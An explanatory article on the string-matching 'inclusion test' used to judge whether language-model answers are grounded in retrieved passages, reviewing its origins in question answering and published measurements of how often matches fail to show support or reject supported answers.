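# Testing whether a model's answer is grounded in its evidence by string matching

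## What is the inclusion test?

The inclusion test is an automatic check on a language model's answers to questions. A program searches a longer text for a string, often a short answer such as "Berlin". If the string is there, the answer passes. Developers and researchers treat a pass as a sign that the answer is grounded, meaning that it is based on evidence in the model's input.

That evidence usually comes from a search system. A language model relying only on its training may be out of date or make things up, so developers often add a search step first. A program searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and adds the best few results to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the pieces of text the model receives are called passages. Passages tend to be short. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020),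 in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, and other researchers later searched the same passages.

A gold answer is the answer that a dataset records as correct, and many datasets list several acceptable wordings for one question. A justification is text that the model writes to support its answer, such as a rationale, a summary of the evidence or a series of reasoning steps. A justification is part of the model's output, whereas a passage exists before the model writes anything.

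### Four versions

All versions of the test use the same function, in(x, y), which equals 1 if the string x occurs in the text y and 0 otherwise. For a given question, let G be the set of gold answers, a the model's answer, p₁ to pₖ the k passages, and j the justification. If the model gives a quotation, let s be the quoted words and d the document it cites as their source.

| Version | String | Text | Result |
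|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer in the passages | each g in G | p₁ … pₖ | largest value of in(g, pᵢ) over all g and i |
| Model's answer in the passages | a | p₁ … pₖ | largest value of in(a, pᵢ) over all i |
| Answer in the justification | a (or g) | j | in(a, j) or in(g, j) |
| Quotation in its source | s | d | in(s, d) for each quotation |

Taking the largest value just means that one hit anywhere is enough.

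People who build search systems look for the gold answer in the retrieved passages. This version of the test measures only the search step, without using the model's answer, and has names such as top-k accuracy, recall@K and coverage. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) defines top-k accuracy as the proportion of questions whose top k passages contain at least one gold answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues reported a top-20 accuracy of 78.4% for their system, against 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword-search method.

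Searching the passages for the model's own answer comes closer to the everyday sense of "grounded". It needs no gold answer, so a developer can run it on live questions whose right answers nobody has written down. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a close relative, a program that audits the logs of question-answering agents. It compares each claim c with the span of source text s that the agent cited for it:

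support(c, s) = 1 if c is a substring of s, or if |T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(c)| ≥ 0.5; otherwise 0

T(x) is the set of distinct words in x, excluding one-character words. A claim passes if the span contains the whole claim, or if at least half of the words in T(claim) appear in the span in any order.

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) used a substring match to check whether rationales written by a model contained the gold answer. They gave the model a question, the retrieved documents and the gold answer, and told it to explain how the documents lead to that answer. They wanted the rationales as training material. Across five datasets, an average of 98% contained the gold answer, counting only questions for which at least one document contained it. Wei and colleagues call this figure a sanity check. Someone checking a deployed system would not have the gold answer, so they would have to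 search for the model's own answer instead.

The remaining version, the verbatim check, applies when a model presents words as a quotation. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) reports a "grounding rate" for evidence that a model extracted from accounts of aviation incidents. The rate is the percentage of extracts that occur word for word in the account, and it is undefined if the model produced no usable extracts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a similar check on answers to clinical questions so that a doctor or nurse could verify a claim without opening the guideline. Their check also accepts small differences in case or symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation.

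Lawyers quote selectively too, which causes trouble for a plain substring search. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, contains model-written answers that join the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applies and skip everything between. Such a quotation is legitimate but doesn't occur in the act as a continuous string. *GRACE* therefore sorts quotations into tiers, from byte-identical quotations, through those that match once the program has cleaned up the formatting, to those whose separate fragments all occur in the act. Below these is a tier labelled "unsupported", which means only that the program didn't find enough of the quotation in the act, whether or not the act supports the answer.

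### A correctness test that looks the same

The inclusion test is easy to confuse with another string search, in which evaluators check whether the gold answer occurs in the model's output. This check is often used to measure whether answers are correct, and it doesn't use a passage.

Suppose a model is given an old passage that reads "Bonn is the capital of West Germany" and is asked for the capital of Germany. If it answers "Bonn", the inclusion test returns 1 because the answer is in the passage, but the correctness test returns 0. If it answers "Berlin", the inclusion test returns 0 and the correctness test returns 1.

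*InstructRAG*, by Wei and colleagues, uses three string matches. Recall@K checks whether the retrieved documents contain the gold answer, the sanity check whether the training rationales do, and accuracy whether the finished model's output does. That output is itself a rationale, so the sanity check and accuracy both search a rationale for the gold answer. But the model that wrote the training rationales had the gold answer in its instructions, while the finished model had to find it. To interpret a result like "the answer appeared in 98% of rationales", a reader needs to know which answer was matched and whether the model had already seen it.

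### How the program decides

Suppose the question is "In which country was Rembrandt born?", the gold answers are "The Netherlands" and "Holland", and the passage reads "Rembrandt was born in Leiden, in the Netherlands." A typical program goes through five steps.

1. It normalises both texts, which means that it puts them in lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". "The Netherlands" becomes "netherlands", and the passage becomes "rembrandt was born in leiden in netherlands".
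2. It splits both into words. The passage now has seven.
3. It takes each accepted answer, or alias, in turn and looks for the same words in the same order, with no gap, anywhere in the passage. "Holland" fails and "netherlands" succeeds.
4. It returns 1 if any alias matches in any passage, and 0 otherwise. Here it returns 1.
5. It averages over the questions. If three questions out of four return 1, the score is 75%.

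Some programs compare raw characters instead of splitting the text into words. The answer "art" then matches "party", and "Oman" matches "Roman" if case is ignored. Matching whole words prevents these false matches, which matter most for short answers and numbers. For example, "8" is a character in "1984" but not a separate word.

Normalisation also varies, and papers do not always describe it fully. The audit program in *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* lowercases text and collapses spaces but keeps punctuation, so its substring search does not match "Washington, D.C." with "Washington DC". The program then tries the half-the-words rule, which discards one-character words, including the "D" and the "C", and leaves only "washington". Any span that mentions Washington therefore passes, even one about George Washington. Such details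 can change a score, so two scores with the same name are comparable only if the same code produced them.

### Origins in question answering

The test is much older than the systems it now checks. It comes from open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions on any subject from a large collection of text. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a question-answering track in 1999. Each system returned a snippet of text and the identifier of a document meant to support it, and human assessors judged the pair. By the following year, assessors could mark a response "unsupported" if the snippet contained a correct answer but the document didn't show that it was correct.

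Those judgements were hard to reuse. Two systems rarely return exactly the same snippet, so a list of judged snippets is little help in evaluating the next system. The organisers partly solved this with a set of answer patterns for each question, and a program accepted any string that matched one. TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, the official guide to the data, says that the patterns "cannot detect unsupported answers".

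Researchers then turned the patterns on the search step. Saggion, Gaizauskas and colleagues, in *Exploring the Performance of Boolean Retrieval Strategies for Open Domain Question Answering*, worked with 362 questions from TREC 2003 and defined coverage as

coverage(n) = |{q ∈ Q : R(q, n) ∩ A(q) ≠ ∅}| / |Q|

Here Q is the set of questions, R(q, n) is the n top-ranked passages for question q, and A(q) is all the passages in the collection that contain a correct answer to q. The result depends on how passages are judged to belong in A(q). Saggion and colleagues calculated coverage under two criteria. The lenient criterion, which is today's inclusion test, requires only that a pattern match the passage. The strict criterion also requires that a human assessor judged the text to support the answer, and coverage is lower throughout when it is used.

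The score also depends on how much text is searched, because an extra passage can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. In their figures for a search engine called Okapi, lenient coverage was 30.1% for the single best passage, 60.5% for the best ten and 89.8% for the best 200. Coverage can be high even when most of the passages contain no match. At 20 passages it was 69.3%, yet on average fewer than three of the 20 contained a match.

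Coverage was worth measuring because the systems of the time copied their answers from the retrieved text, so they could not answer a question correctly if the answer was not in that text. Karpukhin and colleagues still assumed this setting in 2020. When answers are copied, searching the passages for the model's own answer is pointless because it will always be there, but searching for the gold answer gives an upper limit on the whole system's accuracy.

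The lenient criterion became the convention with neural networks. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) scored its search step by the share of questions whose answer appeared in one of the top five Wikipedia pages. Sciavolino (2021), in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, counted a passage as relevant if it "contains the answer token sequence", where a token is roughly a word. Karpukhin and colleagues gave a stricter definition, which requires a span that *answers* the question, but they measured whether the passages contain the answer.

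Researchers have also used string matching to build training data. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) paired 95,000 trivia questions with documents from the web and Wikipedia and discarded every document that lacked the answer string. They state their assumption that a document containing the answer also answers the question, and estimate that this holds a little over three quarters of the time. In their counterexample, the question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A document that calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 adventure film and names its director contains the answer but never mentions the campaign.

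Some search systems are trained using string matches and then graded by them. To train their system on TriviaQA, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked keyword-search result containing the answer as each question's example of a relevant passage. They dropped a question if none of the top 100 results contained its answer, which cut the training set from 78,785 questions to 60,413. For examples of irrelevant passages, they used high-ranking results without the answer string. Lu, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Passage Retrieval with Improved Negative Contrast*, likewise removed passages containing the answer from the irrelevant examples they drew from keyword search.

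The habit stuck because human annotation is too expensive for research groups at this scale. A top-100 score on the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions can involve 361,000 relevance judgments, and every new system needs its own. A program makes these judgments for almost nothing, gives the same result each time, and needs only the question-and-answer pairs already in the dataset.

### Correctness, support and use

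*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to separate three things that a match can seem to show. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it replies "The capital of Germany is Berlin". One passage in its input includes exactly that statement, and another includes "Berlin has the best night-life".

Correctness concerns the answer and the facts, or in practice the answer and the gold answer. The reply is correct whatever the passages say.

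A text supports an answer if the text, read with the question, gives sufficient reason to accept the answer. The passage that names the capital supports the answer. The nightlife passage does not, because a reader who had never heard of Berlin could not learn from it which city is the capital. A search for "Berlin" returns 1 for both passages. A search for the full sentence would reject the nightlife passage, but it would also reject "Germany's capital city, Berlin", which does support the answer.

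The model used a passage if its answer causally depended on that passage, so that with different evidence it might have answered differently. A model that learned about Berlin in training could write the same sentence with either passage in its input, or with none, so the sentence alone does not show whether the model used a passage. Use does not guarantee correctness either. If a passage wrongly named Munich as the capital and the model repeated it, the model would have used the passage and the passage would support the answer, but the answer would be false.

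Systems that could only copy from their passages rarely gave answers the passages didn't contain, but current models can often answer without any passages. Wei and colleagues gave the TriviaQA questions to Llama 3 70B without any documents, and it answered 80.6% correctly. The documents their search step retrieved for the same dataset contained the gold answer for only 73.5% of the questions.

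## If a passage contains the answer, does it support the answer?

A passage that contains the answer usually supports it. But when several research groups read texts containing the gold answer, they found that between about 13% and 34% gave no reason to accept it, depending on the dataset and how the groups chose the cases.

### What people found when they read the matching texts

The largest check comes from TriviaQA, where every document contains the gold answer. Joshi and colleagues had one person answer 986 questions from Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from web pages, abstaining whenever the necessary facts were missing. The documents were sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. The annotator needed only the minimum required to answer, and fewer documents would have passed if every clue in the question had to be confirmed. For example, one question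 asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A document that mentions only Brigham Young's founding of the city would be sufficient.

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, studied questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several texts. Their dataset WikiHop pairs each question with the opening paragraphs of linked Wikipedia articles. They read 100 samples and judged that the string match was misleading in 20. In 12 the answer didn't follow from the paragraphs, and in 8 Wikipedia disagreed with Wikidata, the database that supplied the gold answers. They did not count as misleading a further 26 samples in which the paragraphs plausibly supported more than one candidate, such as both Suffolk and England as the administrative area that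 West Suffolk belongs to.

Welbl and colleagues also asked three crowdworkers per sample whether the fact followed from the text. In 25.9% of the samples where at least two workers agreed, they judged that it did not. The workers' overall agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.253, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the uncertainty in all these error rates comes from readers disagreeing about how much a text has to spell out.

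In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) ran a much smaller check on passages returned by a search system. They took 20 Natural Questions items for which at least one of the top three passages contained the gold answer. In six of them (30%), the matching passages gave no evidence for that answer. With so few items, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 52%, so the true rate could be well below or well above TriviaQA's.

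In *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation*, Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) trained a search system called DISTDR on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions written to require two Wikipedia passages. DISTDR treats retrieved passages as evidence if they contain the gold answer and a second model picks out that answer when reading them. Zhao and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the chosen passages differed from those human annotators had marked. A single passage was enough in 38% of these cases, the system had found a valid alternative in 28%, and the evidence was wrong in 34%.

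In one of the wrong cases, the question is which New York county has a sister school of Zimbabwe's Guwe Secondary School. The answer is Nassau County, because the sister school is in Carle Place. DISTDR chose a passage about the University of Zimbabwe and one about East Rockaway High School, which is also in Nassau County. Neither mentions Guwe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second model picked Nassau County because it was the only county mentioned.

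The 34% error rate applies only to evidence that differed from the annotators' choice. Zhao and colleagues left out the evidence that agreed with it, which was about 65% of the total by the end of training. If all of that evidence was sound, about 12% of the system's evidence was wrong (34% of the remaining 35%), even though the system used a filter stricter than string matching.

| Check | Texts examined | Cases | No support found |
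|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Wikipedia documents | 986 questions | 20.3% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Web pages | 1,345 questions | 24.6% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Sets of linked Wikipedia paragraphs | 100 questions | 20% |
| Asai and colleagues | Top three retrieved passages | 20 questions | 30% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Only evidence that differed from the annotators' | 50 questions | 34% |

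Larger samples are available when a language model reads the passages. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched 97 million web documents for answers to the 3,610 questions in Natural Questions. For 73.9% of the questions, at least one of the top 100 documents contained the gold answer. They then gave the text around each match to a language model, Qwen3-8B, and asked whether it answered the question. The share fell to 66.2%, so about one in ten of the questions that passed the string match had only coincidental matches. This rate is per question, and a question passes if even one of its 100 documents answers it, so the share of individual documents that match by coincidence could be much higher.

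### The *Sufficient Context* experiment

Those checks start from texts that contain the answer, so they miss texts that support an answer without containing it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error on 115 questions from four question-answering datasets, each with a context, meaning the text supplied to the model. They deliberately made the set hard by including some questions that take several steps and many insufficient contexts that discuss the people or places in the question. Without using the gold answers, annotators labelled a context sufficient if a reader could get a definite, plausible answer from it.

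Joren and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with these labels, including the inclusion test with the gold answer and TRUE-NLI, an entailment model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, performed best. It received the definition of sufficiency and one worked example but no gold answer.

| Method | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
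|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion test | 47 | 7 | 15 | 46 | 0.870 | 0.758 |
| TRUE-NLI | 45 | 3 | 17 | 50 | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 4 | 4 | 49 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

Precision is the share of passing contexts that the annotators labelled sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that pass. Joren and colleagues published these rates. The four columns of counts are a reconstruction: they are whole numbers that add up to 115 and reproduce the published precision, recall and accuracy. They imply 62 sufficient contexts and 53 insufficient ones, and the rates for the other methods fit the same split. (A table in the appendix implies 63 and 52, so the two analyses seem to differ by one label.)

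The inclusion test passed 54 contexts, of which 7, or 13%, were insufficient. Given the sample size, the true rate for material like this could be from about 6% to 24%. The test made about twice as many errors in the other direction, rejecting 15 sufficient contexts. Joren and colleagues remark that it works "surprisingly well", and it produced only four more false positives than the entailment model. The comparison slightly favors the entailment model, because they chose its pass mark to give the best score on these same 115 items.

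The labels record whether a context is enough to answer the question, not whether it supports a particular answer. If two people share a name, the context may describe one while the gold answer concerns the other. The context is sufficient because a reader can get an answer from it, but it doesn't support the gold answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) includes both kinds of method. Some judge the documents without considering a particular answer, while another checks each passage against a sentence of the form "the answer to q is a".

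An insufficient context can't support the gold answer, so the seven false positives are real failures of support. Some of the 47 true positives may be failures too, because a context can support a different answer and only mention the gold one. In this set, therefore, at least 13% of the contexts that passed the test don't support the gold answer. Some of the 15 false negatives may also be contexts that the test correctly rejected.

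The 13% share of passes that were unsupported also doesn't carry over to other systems, because it rises when the search step fails more often. The test passed 76% of the sufficient contexts and 13% of the insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues, using Gemini to label contexts, estimated that 77.4% were sufficient in FreshQA, a dataset with hand-picked source pages, but only 44.6% in Musique, a dataset of multi-step questions. If the test behaved the same way on both, unsupported cases would make up about 5% of its passes on FreshQA and 18% on Musique.

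This would be less of a problem if models declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient, but the 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered anyway. On the insufficient contexts in the hand-labelled set, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained half the time, gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time and a correct one 9.6% of the time. GPT-4o abstained on 61.5% of them, and more of its answers were correct than wrong.

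### How a match can mislead

In many of the published examples, the passage mentions the answer but doesn't connect it to the subject in the way the question asks. One of the questions that Asai and colleagues checked asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the gold answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. Only one of the top three passages contains his full name. It mentions that his work had been published, then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups. A reader who had only this passage would probably answer "Newlands". Another question asks who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883, a US law on government jobs. The right answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The matching passage reports that the act's author later chaired the commission, but that sentence doesn't mention enforcement.

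*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) has an annotation rule to prevent this mistake. A passage counts as answering a question only if it expresses the relation the question asks about, whether or not it contains the answer string.

A matching string can also refer to a different thing with the same name. Gu and colleagues point out that a search for "Paris" also finds documents about a song with that title. In a subtler case from their data, the question is who won last year's women's college basketball championship. The gold answer is South Carolina, and the matching document reports that a team called the Wildcats lost to South Carolina on October 4. That date is outside the college basketball season, so the document is presumably about a different South Carolina team.

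A passage can also mention an answer in order to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the phrase "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which a string search counts as a match for Edward Hopper. The phrase illustrates a weakness of the correctness test, but it would also produce a false match in the inclusion test if it appeared in a passage. Hypothetical statements can cause the same error. Given the sentence "If parliament had voted the other way in 1991, Bonn would still be Germany's seat of government", a model that answers "Bonn" when asked for the seat of government passes, even though the sentence implies that Bonn is not the answer.

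Outdated facts are harder to classify, because the passage may have been a good source when it was written. An article from 2015 that names a country's president supports an answer about 2015. To judge whether it supports an answer about today, a reader needs to know about elections since then, and the string search ignores dates. Joren and colleagues handled this by including the date of the question in Gemini's instructions.

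In a multi-step question, the passages may contain the answer but lack one of the facts that lead to it. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show that Bob was born there. It would if the passages added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A string match finds "New York" with or without those facts. One WikiHop question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The supplied paragraph on the Arabian Sea contains "India", but the reader needs a separate paragraph that places Mumbai in India. The Arabian Sea paragraph also contains "Pakistan", "Iran" and "Somalia", so a string match would accept any of those answers too.

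The problem was more common in MedHop, a companion dataset about interactions between drugs. Welbl and colleagues found that the texts neither established the answer nor made it likely in 32% of the cases they checked, mostly because they left out a necessary interaction between two proteins.

How much a passage can leave unsaid and still support an answer is partly a matter of judgement. Joren and colleagues discuss a context that describes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and states elsewhere that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game. Gemini labelled the context insufficient because nothing in it connects the game to Mickey Mouse, though most people would make the connection from the title.

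A checker with background knowledge can overlook a missing link in the evidence. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a set of multi-step questions whose context was made insufficient by deleting the supporting passages. Before using the questions, the researchers removed those that GPT-4o could answer without any context, so that a model couldn't fill the gap from memory and call the context sufficient.

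### Answers copied from the passage

All these rates are for gold answers. When the program searches for the model's own answer instead, it can find a wrong answer in the passages as easily as a right one.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a dataset containing 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs that do not answer them. Each paragraph had to contain a plausible answer, meaning a phrase of the type the question asks for. One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, a few words later, "the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940". The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" looks like a fitting name.

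The question-answering systems of the time copied their answers from the paragraph, so they always passed the inclusion test. When such a system answers one of these questions instead of abstaining, the result is a false positive, but its inclusion score stays at 100% however often this happens.

The plausible answers often misled the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested. When the systems answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the plausible answer in 49% to 55% of cases. Human readers who made the same mistake gave it in 46% of cases.

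Rajpurkar and colleagues also sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by what made them unanswerable. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date. For example, one paragraph gives the sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report, but the question asks about the fourth. Antonyms accounted for 20 and an added or removed negation for 9. Seven turned out to be answerable. People wrote these questions to mislead, so the proportions may not match those in ordinary use.

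Recent extraction systems can have the same problem. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) reports on a system that extracts clauses from contracts. The system returned at least one candidate for 45.4% of the 2,938 questions with no annotated answer in the contract. For six types of clause, including non-disparagement, it never abstained when it should have. If a system like this copies its candidates word for word, an inclusion test will reject none of them.

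A model that writes its answers freely could fail the test, but in practice it may copy almost as much. Asai and colleagues found that 99.5% of the right answers from one such model, Fusion-in-Decoder, occurred word for word in the retrieved passages, as did slightly under 95% of its wrong answers. The test therefore hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Some of the "wrong" answers were probably acceptable, since 23 of the 50 errors they examined came from faults in the dataset such as missing aliases, but many wrong answers still pass.

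### Matches by chance

The more text a program searches, the more likely it is to find the answer somewhere by accident. Let q be the probability that an irrelevant passage contains the string, and suppose that all k passages are irrelevant. The probability of at least one match is

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The probability that all k passages lack the string is (1 − q)ᵏ. If the string appears in three of every 100 irrelevant passages, q is 0.03. For a system that retrieves five irrelevant passages, this probability is 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, so the chance of a false match is about 14%. For 20 passages, it is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, and the chance of a false match rises to about 46%.

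| Chance per passage (q) | 5 passages | 20 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the passages are independent, so that finding the string in one makes it no more or less likely in the next. Search results rarely are, because they tend to come from the same few articles and repeat the same names, which makes matches cluster. The chance of at least one match would be 3% if all 20 passages were copies of one, and 20 × 3% = 60% if no two passages ever matched together. The 46% lies between these limits, and clustering makes the real figure lower.

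A second effect raises q. The search step selects passages that resemble the question, and a passage about the right subject is more likely than a random one to mention the answer for some unrelated reason. A value of q measured on random text would therefore be too low.

Short and common answers have the highest q. "Two", "France" and "1984" appear in all sorts of text, whereas a passage that contains "Ruben Cardenas Ramirez" is probably about him. So a pass is weak evidence of support when the answer is a number or a country, and stronger evidence when it is a rare full name. An average over a dataset doesn't show this difference.

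Long contexts have the same effect as extra passages. TriviaQA documents average 2,895 words, or about 29 passages of 100 words. If q = 0.03 for each 100 words, an irrelevant document of that length would contain the answer 59% of the time.

String matching separates right answers from wrong ones better when it searches less text. In the Fusion-in-Decoder results, the match rates for right and wrong answers differed by about five percentage points when Asai and colleagues searched all the retrieved passages. When they searched only the top ten, 96% of the right answers matched and 79% of the wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. To estimate roughly how often answers match by chance, a developer can also search for each one in the passages retrieved for some other question. If 30% still match, a score of 80% on the proper passages is much weaker evidence of grounding than it looks.

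## Which supported answers does the test reject?

The test rejects a supported answer when the passage words it differently or gives only facts from which a reader can infer it, as in the examples below. It rejected 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts in Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled set. That total doesn't show which kinds of answer fail, and a fix for one kind often doesn't help with another.

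| Kind | Question | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution? | B. R. Ambedkar chaired the drafting committee. | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar |
| Spelling | Who composed *Swan Lake*? | Tchaikovsky composed *Swan Lake*. | Tschaikowsky |
| Date format | When did the game *Amnesia: The Dark Descent* come out? | It came out on 8 September 2010. | September 8, 2010 |
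| Number format | How many Apollo astronauts walked on the Moon? | Twelve Apollo astronauts walked on the Moon. | 12 |
| Unit | How long is a marathon? | A marathon is 42.195 km long. | 26.2 miles |
| Yes or no | Did Nikola Tesla graduate from university? | He never graduated from the university. | No |
| Calculation | How old was Mozart when he died? | Mozart was born on 27 January 1756 and died on 5 December 1791. | 35 |
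| Several passages | When did work on the Canadian Pacific Railway start and finish? | (1) Work began in 1881. (2) Workers drove the last spike in 1885. | 1881 to 1885 |
| Paraphrase | What did Chekhov do besides writing? | Chekhov practised as a physician. | He was a doctor |
| Translation | Where was Schubert born? | Schubert wurde in Wien geboren. | Vienna |
| Full sentence | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | Jordan rejoined the NBA in March 1995. | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995. |

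Most of these passages state the answer in another form, so a program that knew the two forms were equivalent could accept it. Mozart's age is harder because the passage doesn't state it in any form, and the reader has to subtract. Counts can fail the test for the same reason, since a match report may describe two goals without using the word "two".

Ni, Gardner and Dasigi (2021) point out in *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization* that yes/no answers share no words with their evidence. When such an answer does pass, it may be by chance. For the Tesla question, which comes from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), a search for "no" succeeds because the full passage also reports Tesla's claim to have studied 20 hours a day, with "no Sundays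 or holidays excepted".

### How often correct answers fail to match

Most of the measurements come from studies of answer equivalence, which test whether a model's answer means the same as a gold answer. These studies don't compare the answer with a passage, so their rates don't apply directly to grounding.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged 1,490 answers that 12 systems gave to 301 Natural Questions items. They compared their judgements with exact match, which is stricter than inclusion. Exact match passes an answer only if the whole answer equals a gold answer after normalisation. It rejected 493 answers that they considered correct. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the gold answer but used different words, such as the two forms of Ambedkar's name. Another 20.6% were responses to questions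 that have several acceptable answers, and 15.0% were more or less detailed than the gold answer. Ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers accounted for 14%.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, mostly checked whether the gold answer occurred in the model's output. On Natural Questions, 14.7% of answers were correct but failed the test, and 1.1% were wrong but passed. Since 72.2% of answers were correct, the test rejected about one in five correct answers. On TriviaQA it rejected about one in ten, perhaps because TriviaQA comes with long lists of aliases.

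In a study by Bulian and colleagues, raters considered 55% of the answers that didn't match a gold answer to be equivalent to it or better. The systems copied their answers out of the passage, so every one of those answers would pass an inclusion test against the passage. The 55% therefore reflects gaps in the gold answers' coverage, not how often a passage search fails.

String matching still rejects correct answers from newer models. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, originally counted 168 of 3,042 model-item pairs as wrong both with and without the relevant clause in the input. The researchers read the items behind most of these pairs and found that the models had often given the right answer in different words. The answer "the entire limb" failed because the key had an underscore between "entire" and "limb". Another failed because the model wrote "2-6"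 with a longer dash.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, come closer to measuring support. They studied search agents built on DeepSeek models and had two panels of AI reviewers compare answers with source paragraphs. The sample included 475 answers that two model graders had accepted but exact match had rejected. One panel found that the paragraphs established the requested answer in 367 of these cases (77%), and the other found this in 373 (79%). Both left the remaining cases unresolved. These percentages are not a general rate, because the sample deliberately included many doubtful questions and both panels used the same family of models. But the counts show that exact match rejected hundreds of answers from recent models because of their wording, although the evidence supported them.

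Findings about names, dates, units and synonyms also apply to passages, because a passage can differ from an answer in the same ways a gold answer can, but findings about faulty or incomplete gold answers mostly don't, because this test searches a passage instead. In one of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples, a model gives "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing, but the only gold answer is "Peking". A search for "Jicheng" would succeed in a passage that mentions the name.

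An answer that is less detailed than the passage can still pass, but a more detailed one fails. The answer "1960" passes if the passage has "July 4, 1960", while the answer "July 4, 1960" fails if the passage has only "1960". The test is right to reject the second answer, because the passage doesn't support the month and day.

Answer-equivalence studies also miss some failures. The gold answer to the Mozart question would be "35", so those studies would not count a model's answer of "35" as rejected. The inclusion test rejects the same answer because "35" does not appear in the passage. Calculated answers and yes/no answers are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for the inclusion test than these studies suggest. On the other hand, a passage may give a name in several forms, and the answer needs to match only one of them.

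### Alias lists

The most direct fix is to search for every known name of the answer. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) took aliases from Freebase, a large database of facts, except for TriviaQA, which comes with aliases from Wikipedia. For Sun Life Stadium, Freebase supplied five other names, including Joe Robbie Stadium. The longer lists raised their system's exact-match accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. They read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged at least 47 of each 50 correct.

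Si and colleagues also searched passages with the same lists, which makes theirs the most relevant of these studies. The number of TriviaQA training questions with a match somewhere in the top 100 passages rose from 62,707 to 67,526, or by 7.7%. On the other two datasets it rose by about 1%. They then read 50 passages per dataset that matched only through an alias:

| Dataset | Correct | Wrong | Debatable or invalid |
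|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| SQuAD | 31 | 16 | 3 |

Aliases were thus less reliable for searching passages than for comparing two answers. This makes sense because a model's answer is at least an attempt to answer the question, while a passage mentions many things unrelated to it. For example, the answer to a question about how many groups of organisms a study reclassified is 3, and its alias "III" matched a passage about the "APG III system" of plant classification.

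In 10 of the 16 SQuAD errors, only one particular name answered the question, and the alias was a different name. For example, the answer to a question about Everton football club's nickname is "the people's club". Freebase lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, so any passage that gives the club's ordinary name passes the test.

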